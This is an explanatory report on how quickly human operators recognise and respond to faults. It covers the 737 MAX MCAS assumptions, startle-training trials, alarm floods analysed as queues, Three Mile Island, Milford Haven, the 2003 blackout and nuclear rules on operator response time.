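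In its final form, MCAS could move the stabilizer for about nine seconds at a time. A pilot who responded in four seconds would interrupt the movement before it was half complete, but one who took more than 10 would respond only after it had finished. The simulator result came from a single test pilot, so it doesn't show how often airline pilots would be that slow. Even so, one such failure was enough reason to doubt the assumption, because test pilots know that something may go wrong and have more practice than most pilots at handling it.

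The NTSB examined the assumption in its safety recommendations of September 2019. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement, so the pilots had only one problem to solve. In the accident flights, the false sensor readings also set off a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The stick shaker began around liftoff, and the crews were already dealing with these alerts when MCAS first pushed the nose down.

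Boeing expected pilots to follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, using two switches to cut off electric power to the stabilizer's motor. But in a typical runaway the stabilizer keeps moving, whereas MCAS moved it for several seconds, stopped, and then started again. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air pilots had no reason to suspect it and, in Landman's terms, no frame for what they were seeing.

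According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew of flight 302 took about 35 seconds from the first automatic nose-down movement to call for the cutoff switches. They had guidance that Boeing and the FAA issued after the first crash. By then the aircraft was badly out of trim and flying fast, and they could not correct the trim by hand. A different Lion Air crew had survived the same fault the day before the first crash, after several activations, but a third pilot in the cockpit helped them diagnose the problem.

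The four-second figure is plausible for a pilot who recognizes a single fault and knows the remedy, but not for a crew who must first find the right problem among several alerts. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, considering all the alerts a fault could produce, and check other aircraft designs for the same weakness. It also asked for better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and for displays that help crews identify the most important fault.

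### Whether training helps

NLR and the airline KLM developed a short routine for pilots to use after any startling or surprising event. Pilots first move back from the controls, breathe deeply and check on their colleague. Then they call out what they observe without interpreting it, and only after that they decide what to do. Forty-four KLM pilots took part in a trial of the training, which took 1.5 hours in a classroom and an hour of coaching in a simulator.

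Instructors observed 19 of the pilots both before and after the full training. The number who called out their observations rose from 8 to 16, the only statistically significant improvement. The number who checked on their colleague rose from 4 to 13, while the number who stayed calm fell from 17 to 15. NLR used the instructors' observations to judge whether pilots handled events better, but did not report whether they responded faster.

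Calling out observations may prevent hasty conclusions, but the instructors had just taught it. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the change came from the routine. Some of it could have come from practice or from differences between the scenarios, since the first test was a display failure and the last a lightning strike.

The pilots rated the training 8.3 out of 10 on average. Two months later, half of the 18 who answered a follow-up questionnaire had experienced a startling or surprising event, but only one of them had used the routine to control their emotions. Seven respondents had found the routine calming in other circumstances. *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2019) reports another trial, in which 38 airline pilots learned a different method by video. Only 18 percent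 applied it in the training scenario that followed.

Two experiments with control groups give a better test. In *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) taught 12 pilots a routine called COOL: calm down, observe, outline the problem, and lead by making and carrying out a plan. Another 12 pilots had the same briefing on startle and practiced in the same scenarios without the routine. In four new emergencies, the pilots who learned COOL made better decisions, but their immediate responses were worse. They sometimes started the routine at the wrong moment, despite being told to get the aircraft under control first.

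Piras and colleagues tried to fix this with a simpler routine called ABC, for aviate, breathe and check, which puts control of the aircraft first. They compared 13 trained pilots with 12 untrained ones in two of the same emergencies. Performance, stress and mental effort did not differ significantly between the groups. In one scenario, cargo slid toward the tail during takeoff, and using full flaps to land would have made the aircraft harder to control. Two of the 13 trained pilots and 5 of the 12 untrained ones selected full flaps. In the other, one flap failed to extend, and 6 of 11 trained pilots and 5 of 12 untrained ones made the equivalent mistake. The groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

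So far, no trial has shown that these routines make pilots respond faster. One controlled experiment found better decisions but worse immediate responses, and the other found no significant improvement in performance. Chen and colleagues did not train anyone, so their experiment cannot show whether the routines speed up responses. They found that pilots with more flying hours slowed down less on the button task, but those pilots were also older and may have differed in other ways.

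The COOL routine, with its pause to breathe and observe, is meant for situations without an immediate threat, but a surprised pilot may not be able to tell whether there is one. Landman and colleagues therefore also recommend varied and unpredictable training, so that pilots practice working out what has gone wrong as well as carrying out the procedure. That would at least address the weakness Casner and co-authors found, since pilots who always know which emergency is coming never practice recognizing it.

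## Alarm floods and the rate an operator can handle

The 737 MAX crews had to make sense of several alerts caused by one faulty sensor. In a refinery or chemical plant, one fault can set off hundreds of alarms, the term these industries use for alerts that require a response. An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than an operator can manage, commonly defined as more than ten in ten minutes. An operator in a flood may handle each alarm quickly and still reach the important one too late because so many others came before it.

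### How one fault sets off hundreds of alarms

The temperatures, pressures, levels and flows in a plant depend on one another, so a fault in one place often spreads, as *A Framework for Plant Topology Extraction Using Process Mining and Alarm Data* (2020) explains. VanCamp (2016), in *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, gives the example of a pump that stops unexpectedly. The operator gets separate alarms for the pump, low flow at its outlet and low pressure. The control system's automatic response to the shutdown may then cause more alarms. Many alarm limits are also set for normal operation, so during a shutdown they trigger alarms for conditions that operators would expect.

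Some alarms are repeats. Two alarms may cover the same measurement, or a signal may hover around its limit and cross it again and again, which engineers call chattering. A common criterion for chattering is three or more alarms within a minute, so one chattering signal could cause a flood by itself. VanCamp reports that as few as ten sources, out of many thousands, can produce about 80 percent of a plant's alarms, and that peaks above 250 alarms in ten minutes are common in poorly performing systems.

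For *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, Reising and Montgomery (2005) collected data from 37 operator consoles, mainly in North America. Thirty-five had ten-minute periods with 31 to 50 alarms, and 24 had at least one period with more than 100. Typical consoles may be worse, because companies mostly supplied data from their better ones.

An average can hide these peaks. One plant that VanCamp describes averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, but 100.7 during floods and 7.9 the rest of the time. That means the plant was in a flood about 9 percent of the time, and more than half of its alarms came during floods.

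### The operator as a queue

Alarms that arrive while the operator is busy have to wait, like customers in a shop with one cashier. How long they wait depends on the arrival rate λ, which is the number of alarms per unit of time, and the handling time s, which is the average time the operator spends on each. Their product is the load:

ρ = λs

If ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and each takes 30 seconds to handle, the operator has 300 seconds of work in 600 seconds, a load of 0.5.

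Some alarms have to wait even when the load is below one, because several may arrive close together or one may take unusually long. If alarms arrive at random and handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long, the average wait is:

W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

With a handling time of 30 seconds, the average wait is 30 seconds at a load of 0.5, two minutes at 0.8 and 9.5 minutes at 0.95. Going from a load of 0.8 to 0.95 takes a 19 percent rise in the arrival rate and makes the wait almost five times as long. At a load above one, the backlog and the wait keep growing for as long as the flood lasts, so there is no stable average.

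Alarms from one fault arrive in bursts, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts. But one action may clear several alarms, and a *Chemical Engineering* article on high alarm rates notes that operators can do some steps for several alarms at the same time.

The same calculation applies to security centers. If the 1,020 daily alerts in the earlier intrusion-detection example took five minutes each, they would require 85 hours of work a day, so at least four analysts would have to be on duty around the clock.

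### How long operators take per alarm

The Center for Operator Performance, a US consortium of operating companies and automation vendors, commissioned two experiments from Louisiana State University to measure how alarm rates affect people. David Strobhar and Craig Harvey describe both in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*

The first study tested students on a pipeline simulator in ten-minute sessions with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms. Response times were similar at the four lower rates but significantly longer at 20. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010) reports the experiment in full, giving the sample as 39 people and describing a severe drop in performance between 10 and 20 alarms.

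In the second experiment, reported in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011), 25 working pipeline and refinery operators did one-hour runs with 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms per ten minutes. They averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest, when a backlog began to form.

At the lowest rate, 15 alarms at 19 seconds each gave the operators 285 seconds of work every ten minutes, a load of 0.48. At the highest, 30 alarms at 26 seconds each gave them 780 seconds of work every ten minutes, a load of 1.3. If that continued, about 7 alarms would be waiting after ten minutes and 42 after an hour. An alarm that arrived at the end of the hour would wait 18 minutes if the operator took them in order. If each alarm had still taken 19 seconds, 30 alarms would have taken 570 seconds, and the operators could just have kept up. Strobhar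 and Harvey say the backlog developed because operators had to spend more time assessing new alarms.

The estimated load of 1.3 may be too high. If the researchers timed each response from when the alarm sounded, the 26 seconds include some waiting, so the work itself took less time. The calculation also assumes that operators handled one alarm at a time.

Buddaraju found that operators responded significantly more slowly at 30 alarms per ten minutes than at 25. Operators saw the rate of 30 only on a display that grouped alarms by priority, but saw the rate of 25 on both that display and a chronological list. The display probably does not explain the slowdown, since average response times were slightly shorter with the grouped one.

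The professionals also repeated part of the students' experiment. The two groups did about equally well with 10 alarms in ten minutes, but the professionals were about twice as fast with 20. A test with few alarms could therefore fail to show who will cope in an emergency.

### Where the ten-alarm limit comes from

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published the first widely used alarm benchmarks in 1999, in a guide called EEMUA 191. The International Society of Automation followed with ISA-18.2 in 2009, and the International Electrotechnical Commission with IEC 62682 in 2014. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets out their main figures for one operator console:

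| Measure | ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 | EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate in steady operation | About 1 per ten minutes, with about 2 as the upper limit | Same |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Less than 1% | |
| Priority mix (low, medium, high) | About 80%, 15% and 5% | Same |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. EEMUA's 1999 edition already recommended fewer than ten alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset, so that figure can't have come from either Louisiana experiment. VanCamp, who works for an automation vendor and sits on the ISA-18.2 committee, writes that the targets are based largely on the practical experience of the companies involved.

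Reising, Downs and Bayn (summarized in Reising and Montgomery) checked the limit in 2004 by analyzing videos of operators responding to upsets in realistic simulator training. They estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds. Earlier research on mental workload suggested keeping people busy no more than 80 percent of the time. Dividing 49 by 0.8 gives about 61 seconds per alarm, or roughly ten alarms in ten minutes.

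This supports the limit, but the researchers did not vary the alarm rate to find where performance broke down. The result also depends on the 80 percent allowance and the type of alarm. With the same allowance and the handling times of 19 to 26 seconds from the pipeline simulation, an operator could handle about 18 to 25 alarms in ten minutes. Alarms in the refinery training may have needed more complicated responses.

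Strobhar and Harvey regard the published limits as conservative. But their participants had no other work to do, whereas a real operator also has to monitor the process, talk to colleagues and make adjustments. EEMUA warned that fewer than ten alarms could be difficult if several needed a complex response. Ten in ten minutes is therefore a reasonable planning figure, with some experimental support, but an operator may become overloaded at a rate well below or well above it.

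The benchmark for steady operation allows much more time per alarm. The IChemE Safety Centre assumes an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. The operator spends part of that time waiting for the process to respond and could deal with another alarm meanwhile.

### Reducing the number of alarms

Alarm rationalization means reviewing every alarm to decide whether it is needed, what its limit should be and how urgent it is. Removing alarms that require no action lowers the arrival rate. Engineers can also stop chattering with hysteresis, a gap between the value that starts an alarm and the value that clears it. In *OperAItor*'s (2026) formula, a high alarm starts when the measurement reaches a limit L and clears only when it falls below L − h. With a limit of 100°C and an h of 3°C, a temperature that wavers between 98°C and 101°C causes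 one alarm instead of one each time it reaches 100°C. If h is too large, the alarm stays on long after the problem has gone.

One site in Reising and Montgomery's study cut its average alarm rate by about a third through rationalization, even though it ended with nearly 20 percent more configured alarms. It then reviewed its most frequent alarms every month, and by the third year its alarm rate was about 6 percent of what it had been at the start. Another site cut its average rate by about 75 percent in six months but still had high rates after major upsets. Removing nuisance alarms reduces floods less than it reduces the average rate, because many of the alarms in a flood correctly report the effects of a fault.

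Plants can reduce floods more directly by changing which alarms are active in each operating state. When a compressor stops, for example, the system can suppress the low-flow alarms that normally follow. Besuijen, Blickensderfer and colleagues tested this with 11 working operators at a Canadian ethylene plant (*How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?*, Chemical Processing, 2021). In a simulator, the operators had to isolate the plant after a compressor stopped and find an open valve that their display showed as closed.

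The original alarm system produced about 250 alarms, and the state-based one produced about five. Handling 250 alarms at 19 seconds each would take 79 minutes, but no run lasted more than 45 minutes, so the operators could not have spent 19 seconds on each alarm.

The operators reported a much lower workload with five alarms, but the plant burned off about the same amount of gas between the first alarm and the moment the operator identified the faulty valve. This suggests that fewer alarms did not help operators find the valve much sooner, even though they knew in advance that a valve would fail. Automating most of the shutdown cut the operator's actions from about 120 to 8 and reduced both the workload and the gas burned. In the queue model, this kind of automation gives the operator more time for alarms but doesn't change how often they arrive.

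### Changing the order

Assigning priorities changes which alarms wait, though the total work stays the same. With the recommended mix, 30 alarms include about six of high or medium priority. At 26 seconds each, these take 156 seconds, a load of 0.26. An operator who handles them first can respond to them quickly, leaving only low-priority alarms in the backlog. If the three priorities were equally common, the high- and medium-priority alarms alone would bring the load to 0.87, and many of them would have to wait too.

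Operators in the second Louisiana experiment behaved in roughly this way, keeping their response times to high- and medium-priority alarms about the same by spending less time on the rest. Grouping alarms by priority on the screen helped the students significantly but not the professionals. Strobhar and Harvey suggest that the professionals saw too few high-priority alarms for the grouping to matter.

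Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested alarm prioritization in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most of their 92 participants were chemical engineering students. In the flood scenario, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor, and participants had to keep it under control for 18 minutes. Those with prioritized alarms kept control for longer and were less likely to let the reactor get dangerously hot. The number of alarms did not differ significantly between the groups, so the benefit probably came from knowing which to deal with first. But the prioritized group set the cooling less accurately. The difference in errors was also one of 31 comparisons, some of which could be significant by chance.

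### Grouping by cause and advice from AI

A system could also show one message for the original fault and list all the alarms it caused underneath. This lowers the arrival rate, but the operator may need longer to understand each message. The system first has to work out which alarms the fault caused. *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023) describes methods such as Granger causality, which tests whether past values of one signal help predict another, but notes that consequence alarms are hard to suppress properly.

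Amazu and colleagues tested a related kind of help, an AI system that detected the fault early, explained its likely consequences and listed the steps to correct it. In two scenarios without an alarm flood, people with this system reacted and recovered faster than people given only prioritized alarms and on-screen procedures. In the flood, the only significant difference was that people with the AI system acknowledged more alarms. Acknowledging an alarm does not correct the fault, so the experiment gives little reason to expect AI advice to help an overloaded operator correct one.

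*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* found that AI support improved performance and reduced workload, but that operators could lose situation awareness as they came to depend on it. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* describes a system that shows operators what happened in past events and which response worked best. The project team considered it especially valuable for new operators, and the refinery is still evaluating it.

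### Hiding the one alarm that matters

Any method that removes or postpones alarms can hide an important one. A program that has learned that low flow follows a pump failure may suppress a low-flow alarm caused by a separate leak. State-based suppression can also hide an important alarm if the system misidentifies the plant's state. In the ethylene test, a rule that relied on the displayed valve position would have treated the open valve as closed.

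A wrong priority can do as much harm. If 30 alarms arrived every ten minutes and each took 26 seconds to handle, an operator who always took high and medium alarms first would fall steadily further behind on the low-priority ones. After an hour, a new alarm marked low priority would wait about 24 minutes, even if it was urgent.

Showing every alarm does not solve the problem either. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes how new alarms push earlier ones down a chronological list while the operator is trying to read it. High-priority alarms can move off the page while the operator is looking at another screen.

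Designers can reduce the risk by keeping suppressed alarms in a separate list and restoring them when the plant changes state. Alarms that operators hide themselves can return after a set time. The IChemE Safety Centre also suggests applying proposed changes to the past month's or year's alarm records to check which alarms operators would have seen. Designers could add a second, unrelated fault to those records and check whether its alarm still appears.

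## Operator response at Three Mile Island, Milford Haven and in the 2003 blackout

Accident investigations show how operators respond outside experiments. Reports on three accidents are detailed enough to separate when information about the fault was available, when someone understood it, and when someone acted on it. In all three, most of the delay came before anyone understood the fault. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an indicator misled the operators. Operators at the Milford Haven refinery had far too many alarms, while operators had none before the 2003 North American blackout.

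### Three Mile Island, 1979

The reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, heated water that circulated under high pressure and carried the heat to steam generators. A tank called the pressurizer, which held water and steam, kept the pressure steady. A relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too high.

Shortly after 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down within 2 seconds and the reactor within about 8. The pressure had risen, so the relief valve opened as designed. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. The operators had three problems to find, and each took a different time:

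| Problem | Information available | Someone understood | Someone acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed valves blocked the emergency water supply to the steam generators | From the start, on two panel lights | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| The relief valve was stuck open | 11 minutes at the latest, when an alarm signaled water in the basement of the reactor building | Disputed | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| The reactor was short of water | About 5 minutes, from low pressure and a constant temperature | Unclear | About 3 hours 20 minutes |

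Almost all of the delay in restoring the blocked water supply at Three Mile Island came before anyone noticed that the valves were closed. An operator saw after 14 seconds that the emergency pumps were running, but he missed the two lights showing that their valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. Another operator, Craig Faust, checked the lights 8 minutes into the accident and opened the valves at once. The delay added to the confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome.

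The stuck relief valve was harder to find because its indicator light was misleading. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Operators cannot use such an indicator for the last stage of a response, checking the effect, because it looks the same whether or not the command worked.

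Other evidence pointed to a leak. One emergency procedure listed 200°F in the valve's drain pipe as a sign that the valve was open, and another told operators to close a backup valve at 130°F. But a small leak normally kept the pipe hot. The shift supervisor remembered usual readings of about 198°F, occasionally just over 200°F, so the thresholds were almost useless as warnings. During the accident the temperature reached 285°F, but the supervisor recalled readings of around 230°F and attributed them to heat left over from the valve's brief, normal opening.

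The alarms did little to help the operators correct the mistake. More than 100 went off in the early stages, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Pipeline and refinery operators in a simulator needed 19 seconds per alarm, and at that rate one person would need about 32 minutes for 100 alarms. Faust later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave no useful information. The President's Commission also found that the alarm printer ran more than an hour behind and jammed at one point, so the operators couldn't use it to see what had just happened.

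### Why the operators turned off the water

Two minutes into the Three Mile Island accident, large emergency pumps started automatically and began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The most damaging action came about two and a half minutes later, when an operator shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

This followed from his training. Instructors had taught operators to keep the water in the pressurizer at a set level and never to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, because the pressure is hard to control without a cushion of steam. The level in the pressurizer was rising, so the operators concluded that the system had plenty of water.

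Normally that would have been right, but as water escaped through the open valve, the pressure fell until the remaining water began to boil. Steam bubbles in the reactor pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water. George Kunder, a technical superintendent who arrived 45 minutes into the accident, had never seen a high level together with low pressure. The control room crew had not seen this combination either, in the plant or in simulator training.

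About 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes, an average of roughly 320 gallons a minute. The emergency pumps at full flow would have supplied about three times that, but the operators had cut the flow to 100 gallons a minute, which left a shortfall of at least 220. The President's Commission concluded that full flow would have prevented damage to the core even with the relief valve stuck open.

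Nobody is certain who finally stopped the leak or why. During a conference call shortly after 6 a.m., an engineer from the reactor's manufacturer asked whether the backup valve was shut, and someone went to check. The operators closed it at 6:22. One of them testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, but also that they did it because they could think of nothing else to try. If the second explanation is right, they acted before they understood the problem.

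Closing the valve stopped the loss of water but did not replace the water already lost. The operators did not turn the emergency pumps back up until about an hour later, and then only for 18 minutes. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water, and the accident severely damaged the core.

### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of July 24, 1994, lightning disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Operators spent about five hours trying to stabilize the plant. During that time they pumped liquid hydrocarbons into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system indicated it was open. When the vessel was full, liquid overflowed into the pipes that carry waste gas to the flare to be burned. These pipes could not handle so much liquid, and one broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded at 13:23. Nobody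 died, but the explosion and fires caused extensive damage.

In the last 11 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, which is 25 times the usual threshold for an alarm flood. At 19 seconds each, the alarms would have taken one operator 87 minutes to handle, or nearly 44 minutes if the two divided them equally. To keep up, each operator would have had to handle an alarm every 4.8 seconds.

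The vessel had been filling long before those 11 minutes, so they don't fully explain the explosion. Information about the blockage was available for much of the upset, because the vessel was receiving liquid that it did not pass on. Nobody found the closed valve before the explosion, so nobody understood the problem or acted effectively in time.

The regulator's case summary, HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, attributes this partly to control panel graphics that did not give the operators an overview of the process. An operator who looked only at the valve indicator would have thought that liquid was leaving the vessel. A display that compared the flow into the vessel with the flow out would probably have exposed the contradiction, since it would not have depended on the valve indicator.

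HSE also criticizes attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The operators could have shut it down without finding the valve, if they had recognized that the plant had been unstable for hours and that they couldn't explain why. But an operator who deals with one alarm after another may never stop to consider this, because each alarm calls for a small correction that seems more urgent.

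### The 2003 blackout

At 13:13 on August 14, 2003, an operator at FirstEnergy, an electric utility in Ohio, was already worried about low voltage and asked for support to raise it, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*. About an hour later, the company's alarm software stopped working and gave no alarm about its own failure. IT World Canada describes this software as the program that gave operators visible and audible signs of events on their network.

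| Time | Event | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 13:31 | A generator at the Eastlake power plant shuts down | They know about the loss |
| 14:14 | The alarm software stops | They apparently do not realize that it has failed |
| 14:32 | A neighboring utility calls about a line that briefly disconnected | Their own system shows no alarm for it |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines fails after touching a tree | They receive no alarm |
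| 15:32 | The second line fails | They receive no alarm |
| 15:41 | The third line fails | They receive no alarm |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer support staff that the alarms are not working | They know that their information is unreliable |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects | The cascade is beyond their control |
| 16:13 | The cascade is largely over | |

The operators worked for 88 minutes before anyone in the control room reported the alarm problem to support staff. They had another 24 minutes before the Sammis–Star line disconnected, but did not cut power to any customers to relieve the remaining lines.

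The support staff received automatic pages when the computers running the alarm software failed at 14:41 and 14:54, and they restarted the main computer by 15:08. They did not know that the operators were missing alarms, and they did not check with them that the alarms were working again. The operators did not know that the computers had failed, and a phone call between the two groups could have saved more than half an hour.

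Calls from outside were of limited help. The 14:32 call concerned a line that had already reconnected. At 15:36, the regional grid coordinator warned FirstEnergy that losing a certain line could lead to an overload, without knowing that the line had failed four minutes earlier. An operator who trusted a quiet alarm screen could treat each call as a separate small problem or as the caller's mistake.

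When the Sammis–Star line disconnected, it closed a major path for power from eastern into northern Ohio and immediately overloaded nearby lines, according to EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*. Protective relays then disconnected more equipment. A relay measures a line's current and voltage and disconnects the line if the readings suggest a fault, often in a fraction of a second. Heavy current with low voltage can resemble a short circuit, so relays may disconnect a line that is merely overloaded. Its load then shifts to other lines, whose relays may do the same. The cascade took about seven minutes, and 50 million people lost power. Relays made most of the disconnections in that time, and no operator could have reviewed each one.

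### Why one remedy would not fix all three

The crews at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven both had a misleading valve indicator and more alarms than they could use. The indicator probably mattered more at Three Mile Island, because the operators cut the water flow within five minutes and stuck to their explanation for hours. At Milford Haven, the number of alarms gave operators even less chance to correct a mistaken view of the plant. Better valve sensors would have helped both crews, but not FirstEnergy's operators, who didn't know their alarms had stopped.

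Removing unnecessary alarms could make a failure like FirstEnergy's harder to notice. Suppose alarms arrive at random, averaging one every ten minutes, the usual benchmark for steady operation in process plants. The probability of hearing none for 30 minutes is then e⁻³, or about 5 percent, so an operator should find that silence suspicious. If engineers cut the average to one alarm an hour, the probability rises to e⁻⁰·⁵, or about 61 percent, and the same silence gives little reason for suspicion.

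A regular test signal could solve this problem. If FirstEnergy's system had sent a harmless test alarm every five minutes, a missed test would have revealed the failure by about 14:19, some 46 minutes before the first of the three lines failed. The test alarm would have to pass through the same software as real alarms, since a signal from a separate program could continue after the real alarms had stopped. A second system should raise an alarm when a test is missed, because people are poor at noticing when something fails to happen.

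### Would faster operators have prevented these accidents?

Shorter reaction times would almost certainly not have helped in any of the three incidents. At Three Mile Island, Faust opened the blocked valves as soon as he found them, and doing so a second or two faster would have changed nothing. At Milford Haven, operators could not have cleared the backlog even by working at twice the usual speed. In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators had no alarms to react to.

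Acting faster can also make an accident worse. The Three Mile Island operators responded quickly to the rising water level, but the core would have survived if they had left the pumps alone. Their response made the real problem worse, as did the first control input on Air France 447.

The claim is stronger if "faster" means understanding sooner. Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The operators closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and the President's Commission reports no serious consequences. However, Davis-Besse was running at only 9 percent power, while Three Mile Island was at 97 percent. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core, so 20 minutes might not have been fast enough at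 Three Mile Island.

In Ohio, too, earlier understanding could have helped. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland before Sammis–Star failed. If the operators had known at 14:14 that the alarms had failed, they would have had almost two hours to check the network by other means. At 15:42 they had 24 minutes to find out which lines were out, decide to cut power to a large number of customers, and do it.

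In each accident, operators could have limited the damage without a full diagnosis, by leaving the emergency pumps running at Three Mile Island, shutting down the refinery unit at Milford Haven, or cutting power to part of Cleveland in 2003. They could see the drawbacks of each step at once, but not the benefit, because they had not recognized the danger. Telling operators to take the safe step whenever they are confused would shorten some delays, but it would also cause unnecessary shutdowns and blackouts. It might not have worked at all at Three Mile Island, where the operators thought reducing the pumps' flow was the safe step.

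### Judging the operators with hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows that it happened. A timeline of an accident encourages this bias because the investigators know which of the hundred alarms mattered and can leave out the rest. The reader then sees a short list of clear warnings, which the operators never had. Even the "information available" column in the Three Mile Island table has this weakness, because a reading can be on a panel without the operators recognizing what it indicates.

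One way to correct for this is to ask what other people did with the same information. At Davis-Besse, operators also cut back the emergency water when the pressurizer level rose. At Three Mile Island, managers and engineers who joined the operators during the morning also had trouble analyzing the situation. Other operators with the same training would therefore probably have made the same mistake.

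The danger was nevertheless foreseeable. The President's Commission found that an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had analyzed the misleading combination of rising level and falling pressure more than a year before the accident. In January 1978, an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that operators were likely to make this kind of mistake. Neither warning reached the utilities. Both people worked out the problem without alarms sounding or a reactor to control, so their success is weak evidence of what the operators should have seen in five minutes. But the manufacturer and the regulator had more than a year to give operators the explanation they lacked.

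The Register (2004) says that the task force's final report on the blackout listed the alarm software's silent failure among the direct causes. NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, took a different view. Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects both a failed alarm processor and a tree touching a line as causes, and instead blames decisions that people and organizations made and could have corrected before August 14.

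NERC's approach is useful for preventing the next blackout, because a utility can trim trees and test its software. It is less useful for explaining why the operators were slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* describes the operators as unaware that three high-voltage lines were out, and they could not respond to failures they did not know about. For the first 51 of the operators' 88 minutes, none of the three lines had yet failed, and the operators could have discovered only that their alarms had gone quiet. This is easy to miss in hindsight, when the full 88 minutes look like one long failure to act.

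## How safety rules allot time to people and when machines act first

If people may need minutes to understand a fault, engineers can have machines handle the first part of the emergency. The time that safety rules give people to respond ranges from half an hour in a nuclear control room to almost nothing in a fighter jet about to hit the ground. Some of these rules are based on measured response times, but the best-known nuclear rule is not.

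### Thirty minutes without operators

Nuclear regulators in Europe generally expect a reactor to get through the first half hour of a serious fault without help from its operators. The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), written for its inspectors, calls for safety systems that start automatically and can work unaided for about 30 minutes. Under this rule, engineers' safety analyses normally don't rely on any operator action during that time. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives example minimums of 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

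ONR explains that the figure rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. It does not come from an analysis of how long operators need, which would vary by event and plant.

The Three Mile Island operators made their most damaging mistake in this period by cutting the flow of emergency water. ONR wants operators to be able to start a safety system early, but not to disable or weaken one that is working correctly while the plant still needs it. A design that followed this rule would probably have kept the emergency pumps at full flow.

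The rule also has to specify when the 30 minutes begin. The Western European regulators' association counts from the event that causes the fault, while ONR counts from when the control room shows that a safety system is needed. If the instruments take ten minutes to reveal a problem, ONR's period ends ten minutes later than the association's.

### Time available and time required

Analysts who count on operators to act after the first 30 minutes must still show that the operators can finish in time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 fire guide, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, defines the time available as the interval between the cue for an action and the harm that follows if nobody acts. The time required is diagnosis time, which covers examining the evidence and deciding to act, plus implementation time, which covers fetching equipment,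 traveling to the right place, doing the work and checking the result.

Suppose the control room shows a fault one minute after it begins, and operators must start a cooling system by minute 50. Analysts estimate that the operators need 12 minutes to diagnose the fault and plan, then 8 minutes to act. The operators would be ready to act at minute 13, but under ONR's rule analysts cannot credit their action until minute 31. Analysts must therefore assume the operators finish at minute 39, with 11 minutes to spare. If the deadline were minute 35, the analysis would fail even though the operators would probably finish at minute 21. The designer would then have to automate the action or justify an exception.

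The NRC also distinguishes a feasible action from a reliable one. If a crew succeeds within the available time in one attempt out of three, the action is feasible. To call it reliable, analysts must show that different crews can repeat it with a high success rate under somewhat varying conditions.

ONR accepts shorter times for simple jobs. A crane driver doesn't need half an hour for diagnosis, because the driver is already watching the load, can recognize the few possible faults and always responds by stopping the crane.

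### Shorter times in the American standard

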